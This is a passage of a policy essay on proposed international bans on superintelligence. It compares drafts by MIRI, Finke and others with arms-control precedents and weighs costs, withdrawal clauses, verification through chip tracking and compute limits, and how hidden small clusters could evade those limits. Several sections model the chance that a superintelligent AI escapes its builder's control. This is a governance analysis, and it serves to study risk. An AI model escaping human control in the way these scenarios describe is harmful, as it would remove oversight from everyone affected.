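On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched a one-sentence statement against superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

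Two longer drafts describe what a treaty would contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a historical precedent for most of the agreement's articles. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets similar limits but would put a council of 15 states in charge.

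Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how such an agreement might end. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) discusses the legal status of superintelligent machines and whether law could prevent their creation.

| Proposal or study | Precedents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Wording of the basic promise |
| | START I and the 1987 missile treaty | Gathering equipment in known places, inspection |
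| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Short-notice inspections, settling disputes |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Blinding-laser protocol | Stopping a new technology |
| | Washington Naval Treaty, START I | Limits below what states already have |
| Finke | Eight treaties, including the NPT and the ABM Treaty | Ending or leaving an agreement |
| *From Slaves to Synths?* | Bans on human cloning and on biological and chemical weapons | Examples of red lines |

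The drafters borrow mostly from treaties on weapons that states already had. MIRI's summary names none of the four bans, although its list of precedents ends with "several other historical agreements", and Finke's eight treaties don't include them either. The drafters' choice makes sense because an AI treaty would need close inspection, which the orbital and seabed bans lack. The annotated draft explains that copying the protocol on blinding lasers would be too weak, because the protocol doesn't stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident, and the drafters want to prevent even an accidental superintelligence.

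The organisers of the red lines call also cite the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention as agreements that rivals reached during the Cold War, according to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union secretly breached it.

The Antarctic mining ban could be more useful to the drafters of an AI ban than they seem to realise. Finke found that none of the eight treaties he studied sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. The mining ban comes close, because the parties can lift it only once binding rules for mining are in force. The Future of Life Institute's statement similarly makes lifting a ban depend on scientists agreeing that AI is safe, though governments would find it easier to check that rules exist than that scientists agree.

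### The price of giving up advanced AI

States give up more by accepting a ban when they expect the payoff soon, and the payoff from advanced AI looks close. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that could automate AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. An Antarctic mine, by contrast, looked decades away.

Investors also expect a large payoff. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI, and planned to spend far more in 2026. This spending shows that companies expect more capable AI to pay off within years. It doesn't measure what anyone thinks superintelligence is worth, because most of the money is for products that fall short of it.

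In the first section, a 5% chance of gaining $100 billion in 50 years had a price of about $0.44 billion, at a discount rate of 5%. If a state instead saw a 50% chance of gaining $10 trillion in five years, to take an invented example, the price would be about $3.9 trillion, or about 9,000 times as much. The larger payoff accounts for a factor of 100, the better odds for a factor of 10 and the shorter wait for a factor of about 9.

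The best argument that a ban would require a smaller sacrifice is that states would still have substitutes. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI and build new systems for specific purposes such as self-driving cars. A state would therefore give up only what more capable general systems could add. That could be modest in medicine if specialised tools do nearly as well, but large in a military contest if a rival secretly built something much better than today's AI.

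Withdrawal clauses could also reduce what states sacrifice by joining a ban, but they are harder to design for AI. Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. MIRI proposes twelve months, during which the other members could make sure the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A state that must give up those means before it leaves gains little protection from the right to withdraw, so MIRI's clause would hardly reduce the sacrifice of joining.

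Finke also recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed term would cap what a state gives up, but Finke warns that companies confident that the limits will expire could spend the term preparing to speed up. The leading air powers' refusal to renew the 1899 balloon ban suggests that the states with the most to gain might also leave when the term ends.

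### Who expects to win, and who already depends on AI

Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. In the hypothetical arms race used to explain the veil of uncertainty, a state refuses a ban once it thinks its chance of winning is above 62.5%. A seven-month lead might convince some American officials that theirs is higher. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead. China might then want the ban more than the United States does, just as Britain wanted a ban on aerial bombing in 1907 more than the countries with better airships did.

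A lead of months is small enough that either side could doubt who would win. Officials may also expect that a slight advantage in AI would speed up research and turn into a lasting one. In that case, uncertainty about the winner would make a ban attractive, but it would also make each side more afraid that the other would cheat.

Nobody depended on Antarctic mining or human cloning when states banned them, whereas 800 million people used ChatGPT each week by October 2025, according to OpenAI. These users would keep the current version under the MIRI plan, but AI companies would lose the improvements they have promised investors. Scher and colleagues expect costs to industry and financial markets. Pachocki's signature shows that the industry isn't united, but unspecified red lines are much easier to support than a halt to one's own work.

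### Could anyone see a breach?

Large AI projects are easier to find than a warhead in a satellite. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and MIRI notes that most of these come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. Scher and colleagues would verify a ban in these steps:

1. Intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips, while inspectors track new ones from the factory.
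2. Owners move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, into monitored buildings.
3. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing AI or training new systems.
4. Training that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations needs approval and monitoring. Training above 10²⁴ is illegal.

A hidden cluster of 16 chips running constantly at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The limits are therefore low enough that cheating with a small cluster would be very slow, unless methods improve.

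But training methods improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match the two-year run in about four weeks. The drafters therefore want to restrict research on better training methods as well. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but new methods would still be much easier to hide than a data centre.

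An AI ban would also have to catch smaller violations. American officials accepted weak verification of the orbital and seabed weapons bans because one or two hidden weapons would not have changed the nuclear balance. The annotated draft's premise is that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If that is right, an AI ban needs far better verification than any of the four bans has.

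### A ban on something that does not exist yet

Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody has built superintelligence, so a ban on it would still come early. They are partly right. As with human cloning in 1997, nobody knows how to make superintelligence, and no company yet earns money from it.

But a ban on superintelligence would have to cover the work that leads to it, and companies already think that work is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In that sense the ban would not be preemptive. The MIRI plan would also have to ban training runs of a size that companies have already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the proposed limit. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the limit, according to the annotated draft.

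The draft treaty sets a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Waiting until a dangerous system existed would mean having to control its use as well as its training. This reasoning is sound, but the limit would also stop companies from training many systems that fall short of superintelligence and are useful and probably safe, and the benefits of those systems would be lost.

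A ban with a higher limit would give up fewer of AI's benefits but leave a smaller margin for error. Governments could also start with red lines on particular uses, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, where the payoff from breaking the rule may be low. Those agreements would resemble the four bans more closely than a halt to general AI development would, but they would do less to prevent superintelligence.

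### When the payoff may be negative

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, he concludes that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. If superintelligence would escape its builder's control, building it has a negative payoff, so a state gives up nothing by accepting the ban.

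The conclusion depends on how likely a government thinks it is to lose control of superintelligence, and on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose a state gains 10 if it controls superintelligence and loses 10 if its rival does, while both lose 100 if control is lost. Suppose also that the chance of losing control is 20% whether one state builds it or both do, and that if both build, each is equally likely to win. These figures are invented. The table shows the average result for one state.

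| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State does not build** | 0 | −28 |
| **State builds** | −12 | −20 |

A state should not build alone, but if its rival builds, it does better by building too. It should therefore hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to build. This resembles the earlier game in which two states build a useless weapon out of fear, so a ban that each trusts the other to keep could stop the race.

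If the chance of losing control is only 5%, a state that builds alone gains 4.5 on average, and building is better whatever the rival does. Both states would still be better off with a ban than with a race, in which each would lose 5. But each would gain by cheating, so the ban would need strong enforcement. With these payoffs, building alone stops producing an average gain once the risk reaches about 9%.

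Believing that advanced AI is dangerous evidently doesn't make people stop building it while they expect others to continue. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and cite Elon Musk's remark that superintelligence would come with or without him. Both run companies that build advanced AI.

Browne's argument therefore supports a ban that everyone keeps, but it doesn't show that governments will accept one. They would have to believe that the danger is serious and that rivals would comply. They might also hope to stop just short of the point where they lost control, and so get most of the benefits without the disaster. Since nobody knows where that point is, this hope may be reckless, but a government that held it would still think it had more to lose from a ban.

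### Drawing the line

The proposals define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The annotated draft defines it as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That definition isn't enough on its own, because nobody could safely prove that a system met it. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

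Inspectors can count arithmetic operations, but the count is only an indirect measure of danger. Better methods would make a fixed limit too generous, so the draft lets officials change it quickly. A ban on machine learning alone could push researchers towards other methods, but the draft's definition of AI may be broad enough to cover a spellchecker. *From Slaves to Synths?* suggests that it may be hard to define in law, using computational terms, when a machine resembles a human mind.

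A ban on advanced AI would also have to separate prohibited work from profitable work. Companies use the same chips, methods and staff to improve a coding assistant as they would to work towards superintelligence. The UN's attempt at a cloning treaty failed partly because reproductive cloning shared a technique with research that some governments valued. In AI, the overlapping research is far larger and already produces commercial products. Exceptions for medical or driving systems would help, but general systems do many of the same jobs, and their makers would ask for exceptions too.

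### Governments that disagree about the danger

Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risks. Finke's proposed treaty assumes that governments already see AI as a threat comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, when states accepted inspections they would otherwise have resisted. Many AI scientists hold that view, but the treaty depends on governments sharing it.

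Public opinion gives campaigners some support. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to come from the 5% of respondents who supported the current lack of regulation, but someone can want more regulation without wanting a ban.

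MIRI suggests building up to a full agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then share information about their systems, and only later limit training. The orbital ban also began with a nonbinding step, and by the time the treaty was agreed, the United States had even less to give up. With AI, several years of small steps could leave governments with more to give up, because companies would have built more data centres and the expected payoff would be closer. The steps themselves would not prevent this, although a frightening accident could still make governments value a ban more.
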